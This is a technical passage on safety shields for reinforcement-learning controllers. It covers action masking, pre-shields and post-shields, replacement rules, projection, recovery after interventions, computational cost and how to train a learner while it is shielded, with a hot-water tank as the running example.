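Suppose the controller in the example chooses the second action under the mask and the result is one unit better than expected. With the masked probabilities 0, 0.6 and 0.4, the scores change in proportion to 0, +0.4 and −0.4. The forbidden action's score receives no gradient. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is a valid policy gradient for the masked policy. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

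A programmer can easily get this wrong by choosing the action with the masked probabilities but computing the gradient from the original ones. The scores would then change in proportion to −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2. The forbidden action's score would fall after a good result and rise after a bad one, even though the controller never tried it.

Huang and Ontañón call this mistake naive masking and tested it in a small strategy game in which workers harvest resources. Controllers trained this way earned as much reward as correctly masked ones on most maps, and more on the smallest, but their policies changed far more abruptly between updates. On the largest map, they needed 49 percent of their training time to reach the target score, compared with 18 percent under correct masking. The mistake is hard to notice because the controller still never chooses a masked action.

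Even correct masking has a side effect. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that a permitted action loses probability when it turns out badly, but a forbidden action gets no such penalty. A forbidden action's score therefore doesn't reflect how dangerous it is, and the controller may prefer that action once the mask is removed.

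Q-learning works differently. It estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action, the return to expect after taking $a$ in state $s$. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe three places where the mask must enter. When the learner explores, it picks at random from the permitted set. When it uses what it has learned, it takes the permitted action with the highest value. And when it updates an estimate, it considers only the permitted actions in the next state, so the error it tries to reduce is

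$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \in P(s')} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Programmers are most likely to forget the mask in the update. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the best permitted action in the next state has a value of 4. The target for $Q(s,a)$ is then 4.6. If a forbidden action in the next state still has an arbitrary starting value of 10, leaving out the mask raises the target to 10. The learner would then favor states because of an action it can never take, so it could never correct that action's value by trying it. Learners that reuse stored steps must therefore store the next state's mask with each step or be able to recompute it.

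### Why continuous actions are harder

If the valve can open to any degree between 0 and 1, the shield cannot list a yes or no for every setting. The nearest equivalent of a mask sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the permitted set and divides the rest by its integral over that set. This is straightforward in one dimension, but in several dimensions there is generally no formula for the result.

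Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, draw actions from the truncated density with a random walk. The walk takes $N^3$ steps per sample for an action with $N$ dimensions, or 1,000 steps for ten dimensions. The exact policy gradient also includes the gradient of the integral, which they could not compute for the sets they used. They treat the integral as a constant, so the learner follows an approximate gradient.

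Their "ray mask" avoids the integral by shrinking the whole action space into the permitted set. It moves each action $a$ along a straight line toward the centre $c$ of the permitted set:

$$a' = c + \frac{d_P(a)}{d_A(a)}\,(a - c)$$

Here $d_P(a)$ and $d_A(a)$ are the distances from the centre, in the direction of $a$, to the edge of the permitted set and to the edge of the whole action space. If the valve may open only from 0 to 0.4, the centre is 0.2, so a choice of 1 becomes 0.4 and a choice of 0.6 becomes 0.3. The gradient keeps its usual form because the shrinking doesn't depend on the network's parameters. But a choice of 0.4, which was already permitted, becomes 0.25, so the same network output gives different valve settings in different states.

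The ray mask requires the permitted set to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the shield must be able to compute the set's centre and edge. Safe actions do not always form a convex set. A car approaching an obstacle may be able to pass on the left or the right but not go straight ahead, so its safe steering angles form two separate ranges. To use the ray mask, the designer would have to give up one of these ranges.

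An earlier method by Krasowski and colleagues is more limited because it requires both the action space and the permitted set to be axis-aligned boxes with the same centre. Fitting such a box inside the true permitted set can exclude many safe actions. Dividing the continuous range into a few fixed settings makes ordinary masking possible, but Stolz and colleagues note that the best policy may need settings in between.

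### What the controller has to supply

A pre-shield works only with a controller that accepts a set of permitted actions and always chooses from it. In *It's Time to Play Safe*, Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) call a pre-shield correct if it never offers a wrong action, so safety still depends on the controller choosing from the actions offered.

A pre-shield cannot stop a controller that ignores the mask, because it acts only before the controller chooses. An engineer can test whether the controller obeys the mask by recording each mask with the action that followed. A single action outside its mask shows that the controller does not comply, even if no accident resulted. Blocking such an action at run time would require a post-shield, which checks the action after the controller chooses it.

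A controller trained with a mask does not learn to manage without one. Huang and Ontañón trained controllers with correct masks and then tested them with the masks removed. On the largest map, the average score fell from 40 to about 17, and the controllers tried to command a nonexistent unit about 150 times per game of at most 200 steps. They still scored much better on that map than controllers trained with penalties for invalid actions. In this game, an invalid command only wastes a turn, but in a physical system a forbidden action could cause an accident.

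A fixed black box, such as a purchased program that reads sensors and outputs one command, cannot take a set of permitted commands as input. Running it again after an unsafe command does not help if it always outputs the same command for the same reading.

A finished controller can work with a pre-shield if its action scores are accessible. For example, an engineer can leave a trained Q-learning network's parameters unchanged and add a few lines of code that pick the permitted action with the highest value. Together, the network and the added code form a controller that accepts a set of permitted actions. A pre-shield can't be used if only the controller's final command is accessible.

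### Waiting as an action

The tank's controller decides once a second. Other systems can act at any moment, and their rules may include deadlines. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues give the example of a light switch that must keep the light on for between 1 and 5 time units whenever it is turned on. A controller can break this rule by doing nothing, so a shield that only forbids actions is not enough.

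Their timed pre-shield therefore treats waiting as an action that the permitted set can include. As long as the set includes "wait", the controller may let time pass. When a deadline arrives, the shield sends the set again without "wait", and the controller must immediately take one of the remaining actions.

The shield keeps track of time with clocks, which all advance at the same rate and which certain actions reset to zero. It divides the possible clock readings into zones within which the permitted set stays the same. In an example with two clocks, $x$ and $y$, the controller may take action $a$ while $1 < x < 5$ and $2 < y < 5$, and action $b$ while $4 < x < 8$ and $3 < y < 6$. If both clocks read 1 at the start and the controller keeps waiting, it passes through five zones:

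| Time since the start | Zone | Actions available | Set sent to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | $z_1$ | None | {wait} |
| 1 to 3 | $z_2$ | $a$ | {$a$, wait} |
| 3 to 4 | $z_3$ | $a$ and $b$ | {$a$, $b$, wait} |
| 4 to 5 | $z_4$ | $b$ | {$b$, wait} |
| End of $z_4$ | $z_4$ | $b$ | {$b$} |
| After 5 | $z_5$ | None | Deadline missed |

At the end of each zone, the shield checks whether any later zone permits an action. At the end of $z_3$, the controller may keep waiting because $b$ is still available in $z_4$. At the end of $z_4$, no later zone permits an action, so the shield removes "wait" from the allowed choices. Neither $z_1$ nor $z_5$ permits $a$ or $b$, but the controller can still wait in $z_1$ because an action will become available later, which is no longer true in $z_5$. An empty list of actions would represent both zones identically, so the mask needs a separate entry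 for "wait".

"Immediately" also assumes that the controller reacts in no time. If a real controller needs 0.2 time units to respond, the designer must include this delay in the model, so that the shield withdraws "wait" early enough for $b$ to take effect before time 5.

Bloem, Jensen and colleagues prove that their timed pre-shield offers every correct action and no wrong one. In their experiments with a simulated line of cars, they used only timed post-shields, so they did not measure how a timed pre-shield performs.

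### An empty permitted set

A shield computed from the safety game never produces an empty set of actions if it starts in the winning region and the environment behaves as the model allows. If the risk threshold is above zero, the set can be empty even under these conditions. Suppose an otherwise harmless action has a 2 percent chance of leading to a state where the lowest-risk action carries a 50 percent risk. The first action's risk is then 1 percent, so a threshold of 1 percent permits it. If the 2 percent case occurs, no action in the new state meets the threshold.

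Pranger and Könighofer call a state dangerous when every available action has a risk above the threshold. Their wrapper then permits only the actions with the lowest risk. If the threshold is 0.01 and the three actions have risks of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.3, the controller may choose either of the first two. This fallback keeps the system running, but the mask of permitted actions doesn't show that they all exceed the threshold. An engineer should therefore record the lowest available risk at every step and count how often it exceeds the threshold.

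A shield without a fallback can leave the controller choosing at random from all the actions, including the most dangerous ones. This happens when the mask forbids every action, because the usual method then gives them all the same large negative score. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it assigns every action the same probability. A program should test for an empty set of allowed actions before it applies the mask.

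A time limit in the query can also cause empty sets. Suppose the tank's query looks only two seconds ahead and treats the environment as an opponent. With the level at 95 litres and the valve long closed, opening it looks safe because the water can reach at most 99 litres. One second later the level may be 97, and the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, which could bring the level to 101. Closing it sooner would break the rule about wear, so no safe action remains. If empty sets often appear shortly after a choice the shield rated as safe, the time limit is probably too short.

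### A wrong translation function

An error in the translation function makes the shield look up the wrong state, so the mask is correct for a state that the environment is not in. Typical causes are swapped coordinates, rounding in the wrong direction and old sensor readings. The clearest sign is a violation even though every action was in its permitted set, but a wrong model can also cause this.

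Comparing consecutive states can reveal some errors before an accident. If the shield's last state was 60 litres with the valve closed, and the next observation translates to 75 litres, the sensor, the translation function or the model must be wrong, because the model allows no such jump. A constant error is harder to find because the changes between states still look believable. If the translation function always reports the level as two litres too low, the shield permits opening the valve at up to 95 litres instead of 93. A programmer can find this error in a simulator by comparing the translated state with the true one, but finding it in a real tank takes an independent measurement.

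Krasowski and colleagues point out that, even with a correct translation function, the guarantee holds only if the observed state is accurate within known limits. If the tank's sensor can be off by half a litre, a reading of 92.8 litres may mean the tank holds 93.3. The shield should then permit only actions that are safe at every level the reading could represent, which rules out opening the valve.

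### Too many actions or states

A pre-shield has to classify every action before the controller chooses. If it checks actions one by one, the computation grows in proportion to their number, as Krasowski and colleagues note. When a pre-shield calculates the permitted set during operation, the mask may arrive after the controller should have acted. Computing the sets before operation avoids this delay but requires storage for every state, and TempestPy, which represents each state individually, is limited to small state spaces.

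The number of possible actions grows quickly when an action has several parts. Huang and Ontañón cite the computer game Dota 2, which has 1,837,080 possible actions. In their own game, a command has eight parts, including the acting unit, the type of action and the target, and their formula gives about 3 billion combinations for the largest map. To avoid listing them all, they have the network choose each part separately, which requires fewer than 1,200 scores, and they mask only the acting unit and the target. These masks still allow some invalid combinations.

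A shield cannot have such gaps. Suppose the tank has two inlet valves and is safe with either one open but not both. If the shield fixes a separate mask for each valve before the controller chooses, the masks must either permit opening both valves or forbid opening one of them even when the other is closed. To avoid this, the controller can choose the first valve's setting before the shield computes the second valve's mask from that choice. The shield must also ensure that every choice it permits for the first valve leaves at least one safe setting for the second.

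## Building a post-shield: checking and replacing the output

A purchased program that outputs one command at a time has no input for an action mask, but a post-shield can keep it safe by checking each command against the permitted set. It is harder to choose a good replacement for a forbidden command and to return control to a program whose last command never took effect.

### One step of the loop

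For the hot-water tank, the shield goes through four steps every second:

1. The shield receives the controller's proposal and the sensor readings. Suppose the level is 93.5 litres, the valve closed ten seconds ago and the controller proposes "open".
2. It translates the readings into a state of the abstract model and checks whether "open" is in the permitted set. Above 93 litres, it is not.
3. It sends a safe action to the valve, in this case "close". It would have forwarded a safe proposal unchanged.
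4. It records the state, the proposal and the executed action, and updates its own state.

The shield must update its state using the executed action, as it does in the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues. If a programmer used the proposed action by mistake, the shield would record that the valve had just opened. One second later, with the level at 93.2 litres, the shield would apply the three-second rule and force the valve open, although opening is unsafe above 93 litres. It would also allow the valve to close a second too early, because the valve actually opened one second later than recorded.

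Unlike a pre-shield, a post-shield doesn't need the controller to report which action it chose, because the post-shield sends the final command itself. This holds only if every command passes through the shield. If an operator can also move the valve by hand, the shield needs a sensor for the valve's position.

The `PostShieldWrapper` in Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy library runs this loop around a Gymnasium environment. It forwards an action if its risk is at most the threshold $\delta$ and otherwise executes $f(s,a)$, where $f$ is a replacement rule the user supplies. The wrapper works with any reinforcement learning algorithm because the algorithm doesn't have to support masks. However, the replacements can bias a controller that is still learning.

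### Shielding a finished controller

The controller needs no information about the shield. The shield tracks anything else the rules require, such as the time since the valve last moved. Every executed action comes from the permitted set, so the system stays in the winning region whatever the controller proposes.

The argument covers only safety. Adding a shield effectively changes the controller's environment, so that "open" sometimes has the effect of "close". A controller that has finished learning cannot adjust to this change, and its performance may rise or fall.

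Bloem, Jensen and colleagues observed both outcomes with simulated platoons of 2 to 10 cars. They trained controllers without a shield to keep the cars close together but at least 5 metres apart, then added a post-shield and ran 1,000 simulations of each platoon. The shield prevented every crash. With ten cars, 983 of the unshielded runs crashed, and the shield raised the average reward from 170 to 608. With four cars, only 13 unshielded runs crashed, and the shield lowered the average reward from 1,070 to 685.

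The four-car controller had earned its high reward by following too closely. The leading car chose its accelerations at random, so it rarely reached its maximum speed and then braked to a stop. The shield had to guard against that case anyway, which required larger gaps.

### Choosing the replacement action

Any action in the permitted set is a safe replacement, so the designer can choose a rule on other grounds. Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is forbidden. The replacement rule determines where the probability of 0.5 goes:

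| Rule | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|
| Always replace with the second action | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Always replace with the third action | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Pick a safe action at random | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Take the next entry in the controller's ranking | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Draw from the policy again until the action is safe | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Action mask, for comparison | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The simplest rule is to replace any unsafe action with a fixed one, such as braking or doing nothing. This requires nothing from the controller, and engineers can study its effects in advance. But few actions are safe in every state. In the tank, "close" is unsafe when the level is very low and "open" is unsafe when it is very high, so the designer has to choose a replacement for each state.

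To pick a random safe action, the shield must know the whole permitted set or test random actions until one passes. Randomness helps when a fixed replacement would keep returning the system to the same situation, but it ignores the task. Krasowski and colleagues cite a comparison by Ceusters and colleagues in which a failsafe controller performed better than random safe actions in controlling an energy system.

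A shield can use more of what the controller has learned if the controller ranks several actions instead of outputting just one. Alshiekh and colleagues propose that the controller list actions in order of preference and the shield execute the first safe one. The list doesn't have to include every action, and the shield picks one outside it only if every listed action is unsafe. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* points out that someone has to decide in advance how many actions the controller ranks. The controller must also be able to output a ranking, which a program that returns a single command can't do.

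If the shield has access to a learner's Q-values, it can choose the safe action with the highest estimated value. Pranger and Könighofer suggest this rule to disturb the learned policy as little as possible. But the estimates can be misleading if the controller learned them without a shield. An action may have a high value only because it leads to a state where the controller would then take an unsafe action with a high reward. The shield will block that second action, so the controller will not get the estimated return.

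TempestPy users can also choose the action with the lowest risk. This makes the most sense when $\delta$ is above zero, because the permitted set then contains actions with different risks. The rule may be more cautious than necessary, since it picks an action with a risk of 0.001 over one with 0.002 even if both are acceptable and the second is far better for the task.

Drawing again from the policy gives the same probabilities as a mask, because each draw keeps the safe actions in their original ratio of 3 to 2. In the example it takes two draws on average. If the safe actions had a combined probability of 0.001, it would take about 1,000, so the shield needs a limit on the number of draws and a fallback rule for when it reaches that limit. Drawing again doesn't help with a deterministic controller, which would return the same action each time.

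### The nearest safe action

When actions are numbers, such as a steering angle or a flow rate, the shield can look for the safe action closest to the proposal. This method is called projection. For a proposal $a$ in state $s$, the shield solves

$$a' = \arg\min_{\hat{a} \in P(s)} \lVert \hat{a} - a \rVert$$

where $P(s)$ is the permitted set and $\lVert \hat{a} - a \rVert$ is the distance between the two actions. A safe proposal has distance zero from itself, so it passes unchanged. Projection requires a meaningful distance, which many discrete action sets lack. It is not obvious, for example, whether "brake" is closer to "turn left" or to "turn right".

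Suppose the tank's valve can admit any flow from 0 to 2 litres per second, and that the rule about wear doesn't apply. If the tank holds 98 litres and its limit is 99, the largest safe flow over the next second is 1 litre per second, because it's possible that no one is drawing water. Projection leaves a proposed flow of 0.7 unchanged and reduces proposals of 1.2 and 1.9 to 1.

The example also shows a weakness of projection. It moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the permitted set, and executing such an action can bring the system to the edge of the winning region. If nobody draws water, the tank reaches 99 litres, where the only permitted flow is zero. In their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues found that a few unsafe proposals in a row could shrink the permitted set to almost nothing. They suggest projecting to a point somewhat inside the set instead.

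A control barrier function builds in this kind of caution. It is a function $h(s)$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The shield permits an action only if $h$ doesn't fall too fast:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\kappa\, h(s)$$

for some constant $\kappa > 0$, so the limit becomes stricter as the system approaches the edge. For the tank, let $h$ be 99 minus the level and let $\kappa$ be 0.5 per second. In the worst case, with no outflow, $h$ falls at the rate of the inflow, so the inflow may be at most half of $h$. That is 1 litre per second at 97 litres and 0.5 at 98.

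If the action enters the system's equations linearly and the distance is Euclidean, the search for the nearest action becomes a quadratic program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. Finding a suitable $h$ is harder, especially when obstacles move.

Model predictive control can also define the constraint. The shield searches for a sequence of actions that starts with one close to the proposed action, keeps every predicted state safe and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. It executes only the first action and plans again at the next step. If it finds no solution, it continues with the remaining actions of the previous plan.

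This backup matters in practice because, as Krasowski and colleagues found, small numerical errors could leave the optimization problem without a solution even when a safe action should have existed in theory. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. They also report that Fisac and colleagues argue that, when the real system is uncertain, the replacement should be the action that takes the system farthest from danger, even if it differs greatly from the proposed action.

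Shao and colleagues avoid the optimization by using an approximation that takes less computation. Their method, as Krasowski and colleagues summarize it, samples several actions near the unsafe proposal and executes the closest one that passes the safety check. If none passes, it executes a failsafe action.

All these methods fail if no safe action exists. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore check for this possibility before deployment. They use a logic solver to try to prove that, for any observation and any state of the shield's memory, some action satisfies every requirement. If the proof fails, the designer has to change the requirements. If it succeeds, the shield can always find a safe action at run time and choose the one closest to the controller's proposal, provided the robot moves as the specification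 assumes.

### Failsafe controllers and the Simplex architecture

A failsafe controller supplies a full sequence of actions, such as braking to a standstill and staying there. To check a proposed action, the shield predicts every state that could follow it and tests whether the failsafe controller could keep the system safe starting from each one. If so, the shield forwards the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the failsafe action, which it verified as safe one step earlier.

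The shield then has to compute only one verified alternative, not the full set of permitted actions, so finding a replacement doesn't take more computation as the number of available actions grows. Krasowski and colleagues call this the only feasible option when there is too little time to compute the full set during operation.

Control engineers have used a similar design, called the Simplex architecture, since the 1990s. It consists of a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler verified backup, and a decision module that switches between them. The module switches to the backup before the system leaves the region where the backup can guarantee safety.

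That region can be much smaller than the winning region. A car may be moving too fast to stop before an obstacle but still be able to steer around it. A shield computed from a safety game would count this state as winning, but a Simplex system whose backup can only brake would have had to switch earlier. However, the Simplex designer only has to analyse one backup controller rather than solve a game over all possible strategies.

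Post-shields and Simplex systems also tend to differ in how long they hold control. A post-shield can replace one action and forward the next, while a Simplex system usually leaves the backup in charge until the state is well inside the backup's safe region, which prevents rapid switching. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues use the broader term "runtime assurance" for such switching designs. They describe their shields as similar, except that their method generates both the safe behaviour and the switching mechanism automatically, and can prove when control will return to the original system.

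### Returning control after a replacement

When a shield replaces an action, the controller's internal state can stop matching the environment. Suppose a program fills the tank in batches by sending "open" for twenty seconds and then "close". At the start of a batch the level is above 93 litres, so the shield keeps the valve shut while the program continues counting. Eighteen seconds later, enough water has flowed out for the shield to permit "open". The program sends "close" two seconds later, and the shield has to intervene again because the valve must stay open for three seconds.

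A policy that chooses each action from the current state alone doesn't have this problem, because its next observation includes the real position of the valve. Recovery matters for controllers with memory, such as programs with timers, digital circuits and recurrent neural networks. A shield that treats the controller as a black box cannot read this memory, so it has to infer from the controller's outputs when it is safe to stop intervening.

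Bloem and colleagues call their hardware shields from 2015 $k$-stabilizing, because they return control within $k$ steps of a violation. The method assumes that the circuit's internal state changed as if the circuit had produced one of the permitted outputs. Since the shield cannot determine which one, it must allow for several possible internal states.

This makes the shield expensive to compute. Let $|R|$ be the number of combined automaton states for the rules that the circuit might break, and $|V|$ the number for the rules that it is known to obey. The time needed to compute the shield is then

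$$O\big(k^2 \cdot 2^{2|R|} \cdot |V|^4 \cdot |R|^2\big)$$

If $|R|$ grows from 5 to 10, the exponential factor grows from about a thousand to about a million. The time grows far more slowly with $|V|$, so an engineer who can verify some of the rules in advance should do so and mark them as verified in the synthesis program's input.

The basic construction also assumes that no second violation occurs during recovery. Bloem and colleagues drop this assumption by restarting the count at $k$ whenever another violation occurs. A k-stabilizing shield is then less likely to exist, because it has to handle more kinds of behaviour.

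Even with the assumption, such a shield may not exist. A k-stabilizing shield must recover within $k$ steps even if the controller behaves as unhelpfully as possible. In *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019) planned missions for unmanned aircraft and found that no shield could guarantee this for some of their rules.

Where no shield can guarantee recovery within $k$ steps, their admissible shields choose outputs that allow the earliest possible recovery if the controller's behaviour helps. These shields also handle further violations during recovery. Humphrey and colleagues could generate them for the aircraft even where k-stabilizing shields did not exist. In those cases, the length of an intervention is no longer limited, but the safety rules still hold.

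### Deadlines and fault models

Bloem, Jensen and colleagues also designed timed post-shields for systems with deadlines, such as the light that must stay on for between 1 and 5 time units. The shield has three modes of action:

- Before any fault, it copies the controller's signals. If the controller switches the light off after 3 time units, the shield does the same.
- After a fault, it may send any safe signal at any time. If the controller tries to switch the light off after 0.5 time units, the shield keeps it on and takes control.
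- At a deadline, it may take a last-chance action. If the light has been on for exactly 5 time units and the controller has sent nothing, the shield switches it off.

The shield cannot detect whether the controller was about to send the signal at that moment, so a last-chance action may override a controller that would have met the deadline. The definition of an unnecessary intervention makes an exception for this case.

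To return control, the shield has to work out how the fault affected the controller's internal clocks. It does this with fault models, each describing one way the controller could have gone wrong. Suppose the light is off, the rules require a signal at least every 3 time units, and the last one came 2 units ago. The controller now sends a faulty "off" signal. In one fault model, this signal resets the controller's clock, so the next signal is due within 3 units. In another, the clock keeps running, so the next signal is due within 1 unit.

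The shield follows both models while it controls the light. If 1.5 time units pass without a signal from the controller, the second model cannot be right, so the shield discards it. The shield returns control when all remaining models match its own record of the light's state and every clock reading.

Bloem, Jensen and colleagues consider several kinds of fault. The controller may jump to an arbitrary state, send a wrong signal but continue in a correct successor state, reset a clock when it shouldn't, fail to reset one, or swap the values of several clocks. A designer can ask for a shield that always recovers eventually or for one that recovers within a fixed time $T$. Both guarantees assume that the controller makes a single, temporary error covered by one of the fault models. They therefore don't apply to a learned controller that repeats the same mistake, although the shield still has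 to keep it safe.

Recovery is impossible if a system never resets one of its clocks and a fault changes that clock's value, because the shield's record will never match the controller again. Covering every fault in a category can also require exponentially many models. With ten clocks, a fault could wrongly reset any of 1,023 combinations, and each additional clock roughly doubles this number. For large specifications, a timed post-shield without a recovery guarantee may be the only kind a designer can compute.

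### Fewer interventions can mean worse behaviour

Most post-shields intervene only at the last safe moment and change the controller's output as little as possible. This minimizes interference at each step but can produce poor behaviour over many steps. For example, a deterministic robot that is programmed to move through a blocked passage will propose the same forbidden move every second. If the shield always replaces that move with "stop", the robot stays safe but never reaches its destination.

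*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2025, demonstrates this on a small grid. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux trained a robot to reach a goal, then placed new obstacles across its usual route. The robot hit an obstacle when it had no shield. When a shield replaced its unsafe moves with "stop", it halted in front of the obstacle and stayed there indefinitely.

One predictive shield checks whether the robot's policy will stay safe over several future steps. If it won't, the shield copies the Q-values of the nearby states and updates the copy by simulating moves with the safety check switched on. The robot then follows the updated values, which account for the usual moves that are no longer available. The Q-values it learned in training remain unchanged.

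Looking only at the next move got the robot away from the obstacle, but it was still circling among a few cells after 30 steps. Looking one step further let it find a way around. Averaged over several starting positions, its route was 6 percent longer than the shortest safe one, partly because the method occasionally makes a random safe move to escape loops. Looking two moves ahead took more computation, about 1.15 seconds per step, compared with 0.72 for a robot retrained with the new obstacles.

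In a second grid, a gate on the usual route stayed closed until the third step. The simple "stop" rule gave the best result because the robot waited briefly and then went through. The predictive shield's routes were about 6 percent longer. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, going around would have been faster, but the "stop" rule would have kept the robot waiting.

Kim and colleagues deal with loops by adding a rule to their navigation shield that can forbid a robot from returning to the same region within a set number of steps. This rule may conflict with collision avoidance, for example in a dead end where the only safe move is backwards, so their check that a safe action always exists must cover both rules together.

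Interventions can also destabilize a system that responds slowly. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) simulated controllers that recommend insulin doses and meals to people with diabetes. Each controller trained on one simulated patient and then treated others. One shield in the study overrode the recommendations according to fixed limits on blood glucose and on insulin still active in the body.

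This rule-based shield often produced worse results than no shield. When glucose was high, it gave a large dose of insulin, which later pushed glucose too low. It then recommended food, which pushed glucose up again. Each correction made sense given the current reading, but together they caused large swings in glucose.

The predictive shield in the same study forecasts glucose levels after each of the controller's most likely recommendations and lowers the probability of those predicted to take glucose outside a safe range. With one of the stronger controllers, it raised the share of time that type 2 patients with insulin pumps spent in the target range by about 14 percentage points, to 93 percent. For type 2 patients without pumps, it raised the same controller's figure by about 4 points but made glucose more variable, so more than one measure of safety is needed to assess its effect.

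Kwon and colleagues also had to stop their predictive shield from intervening too often. When glucose was between 60 and 80 milligrams per decilitre, small forecast errors could trigger repeated recommendations of sugar. They therefore pause the predictions in this range and let the controller act alone. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates. The pause makes the shield more stable, but it leaves the controller unsupervised between 60 and 70, where glucose is already below the clinical limit.

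The rule-based shield sometimes did better than the predictive shield when the controller was very poor, as with one that kept glucose in the target range less than 40 percent of the time. The predictive shield mostly chooses among the doses the controller ranks highest, which helps little if all of them are bad. A shield that stays close to the controller's output therefore suits a competent controller better than a weak one.

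### The cost of checking every action

A post-shield delays every command, including the safe ones that it forwards. The delay is very short when the shield looks up the action in a precomputed table. It becomes significant when the shield has to solve equations or predict future states at each step, which is common with continuous states because no table can list them all.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this extra computing time for two navigation tasks, using shields with 1,000 logical formulas each. In a simple two-dimensional world, an episode took 31 to 40 times as long to compute with the shield as without it. In a robot navigation task, it took about 4.5 times as long. The shield changed only 5 to 11 percent of the actions in the two-dimensional world, so most of the computing time there went into approving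 actions that were already safe.

The controllers still needed a shield. The five best controllers for the two-dimensional world had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verification program found inputs for which each would act unsafely. In further runs, their collision rates were between 0.2 and 0.6 percent without a shield and zero with it.

Corsi and colleagues reduced the shield's computation by finding out in advance where it was unnecessary. They divided the possible inputs into regions and used random samples to estimate which regions were safe. They then used a verification program called Marabou to try to prove that the neural network acts safely on every input in those regions, and counted any region where the proof failed as unsafe. This left about 60,000 unsafe regions in the two-dimensional world, so they merged neighbouring ones to make the lookup faster. The merged regions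 may include some safe inputs, so the shield may run more often than necessary, but it still runs on every unsafe input.

During operation, the system checks whether the current input lies in an unsafe region and calls the shield only if it does:

| Task | Steps on which the shield ran | Computing time with full shield | Computing time with selective shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional world | 29 to 45 percent | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times |
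| Robot navigation | 1 to 62 percent | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

All times are multiples of the time without a shield. The proofs for the two-dimensional world ran before deployment and took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per controller. For the robot, Corsi and colleagues skipped the proofs to save time and relied on the sampling estimates. The robot's shield gives a weaker guarantee because a region that passed the sampling test might still contain an unsafe input.

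Selective checking also gives up one of the main advantages of a post-shield. The verification program needs the controller's neural network, so the method doesn't work with a black-box controller. Every update to the network also requires new proofs. If the rules depend on past actions, as the tank's three-second rule does, the shield must keep recording the executed actions even when it isn't checking them.

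When a controller's internals can't be inspected, the shield has to check every action it proposes within the time available. The designer should measure the slowest check as well as the average one, because a single late command can cause an accident. If a check might exceed the time limit, the shield needs a safe action ready before the check begins. A failsafe plan from the previous step can provide that action.

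## Training a controller while it is shielded

Under a pre-shield, every reward a learner receives is for the action it chose. Alshiekh and colleagues describe this as learning in a decision process from which the shield has removed the unsafe actions. Under a post-shield, the learner may propose one action and receive the reward for another, so the designer has to decide which of the two the learner should update.

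### One update of a Q-table

Suppose the hot-water tank holds 95 litres, the valve has been closed for ten seconds, and the valve has a trickle setting. The learner keeps its Q-values in a table. For this state they are −10 for "open", −14 for "trickle" and −16 for "close", all negative because every reward is negative. The learner proposes "open" because it has the highest Q-value, and the post-shield executes "close" instead. The reward is −2, and the highest Q-value in the next state is −10.

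Q-learning moves an estimate part of the way towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the target is −2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −11. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.5, the estimate moves halfway to that target. This leaves open which action $a$ to enter in the formula.

Krasowski and colleagues call the record of one step (state, action, next state and reward) a learning tuple, and distinguish four versions. The next state is always the one that followed the executed action. The versions differ in which action they record and in whether they subtract a penalty of 10 from the reward.

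| What the learner updates | Name of the tuple | Open | Trickle | Close | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | −10 | −14 | −16 | Open |
| Proposed action, with the reward received | Naive | −10.5 | −14 | −16 | Open |
| Executed action, with the reward received | Safe action | −10 | −14 | −13.5 | Open |
| Proposed action, with a penalty | Adaption penalty | −15.5 | −14 | −16 | Trickle |
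| Proposed action with a penalty, and executed action without one | Both | −15.5 | −14 | −13.5 | Close |

With the naive tuple, "open" gradually becomes another label for "close". If the learner repeats the step often enough, the value of "open" settles at −11, the true value of closing the valve. The learner may keep proposing "open" forever, but its estimate of what will happen is correct.

Updating only the executed action gives "close" an accurate value but leaves "open" at −10, because the shield always blocks it. This can keep the learner from using a better action. If trickling is worth −10.5 and closing is worth −11, trickling is the better choice. But even after random exploration has given trickling its true value, the learner still picks "open" at −10, and the shield closes the valve. Starting the table at zero makes this worse, because every action the shield blocks then keeps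 the highest value in the table.

This problem disappears if the shield replaces a blocked proposal with the safe action that has the highest estimated value, and the learner ignores forbidden actions when it looks up the best value in the next state. Without these changes, the common advice to credit the reward to the executed action is incomplete. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives this advice because a post-shield can otherwise break the link between an action and its reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says more carefully that the part of the learner that estimates values should learn from the executed action, not only from the unsafe proposal.

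### When the shield is still learning too

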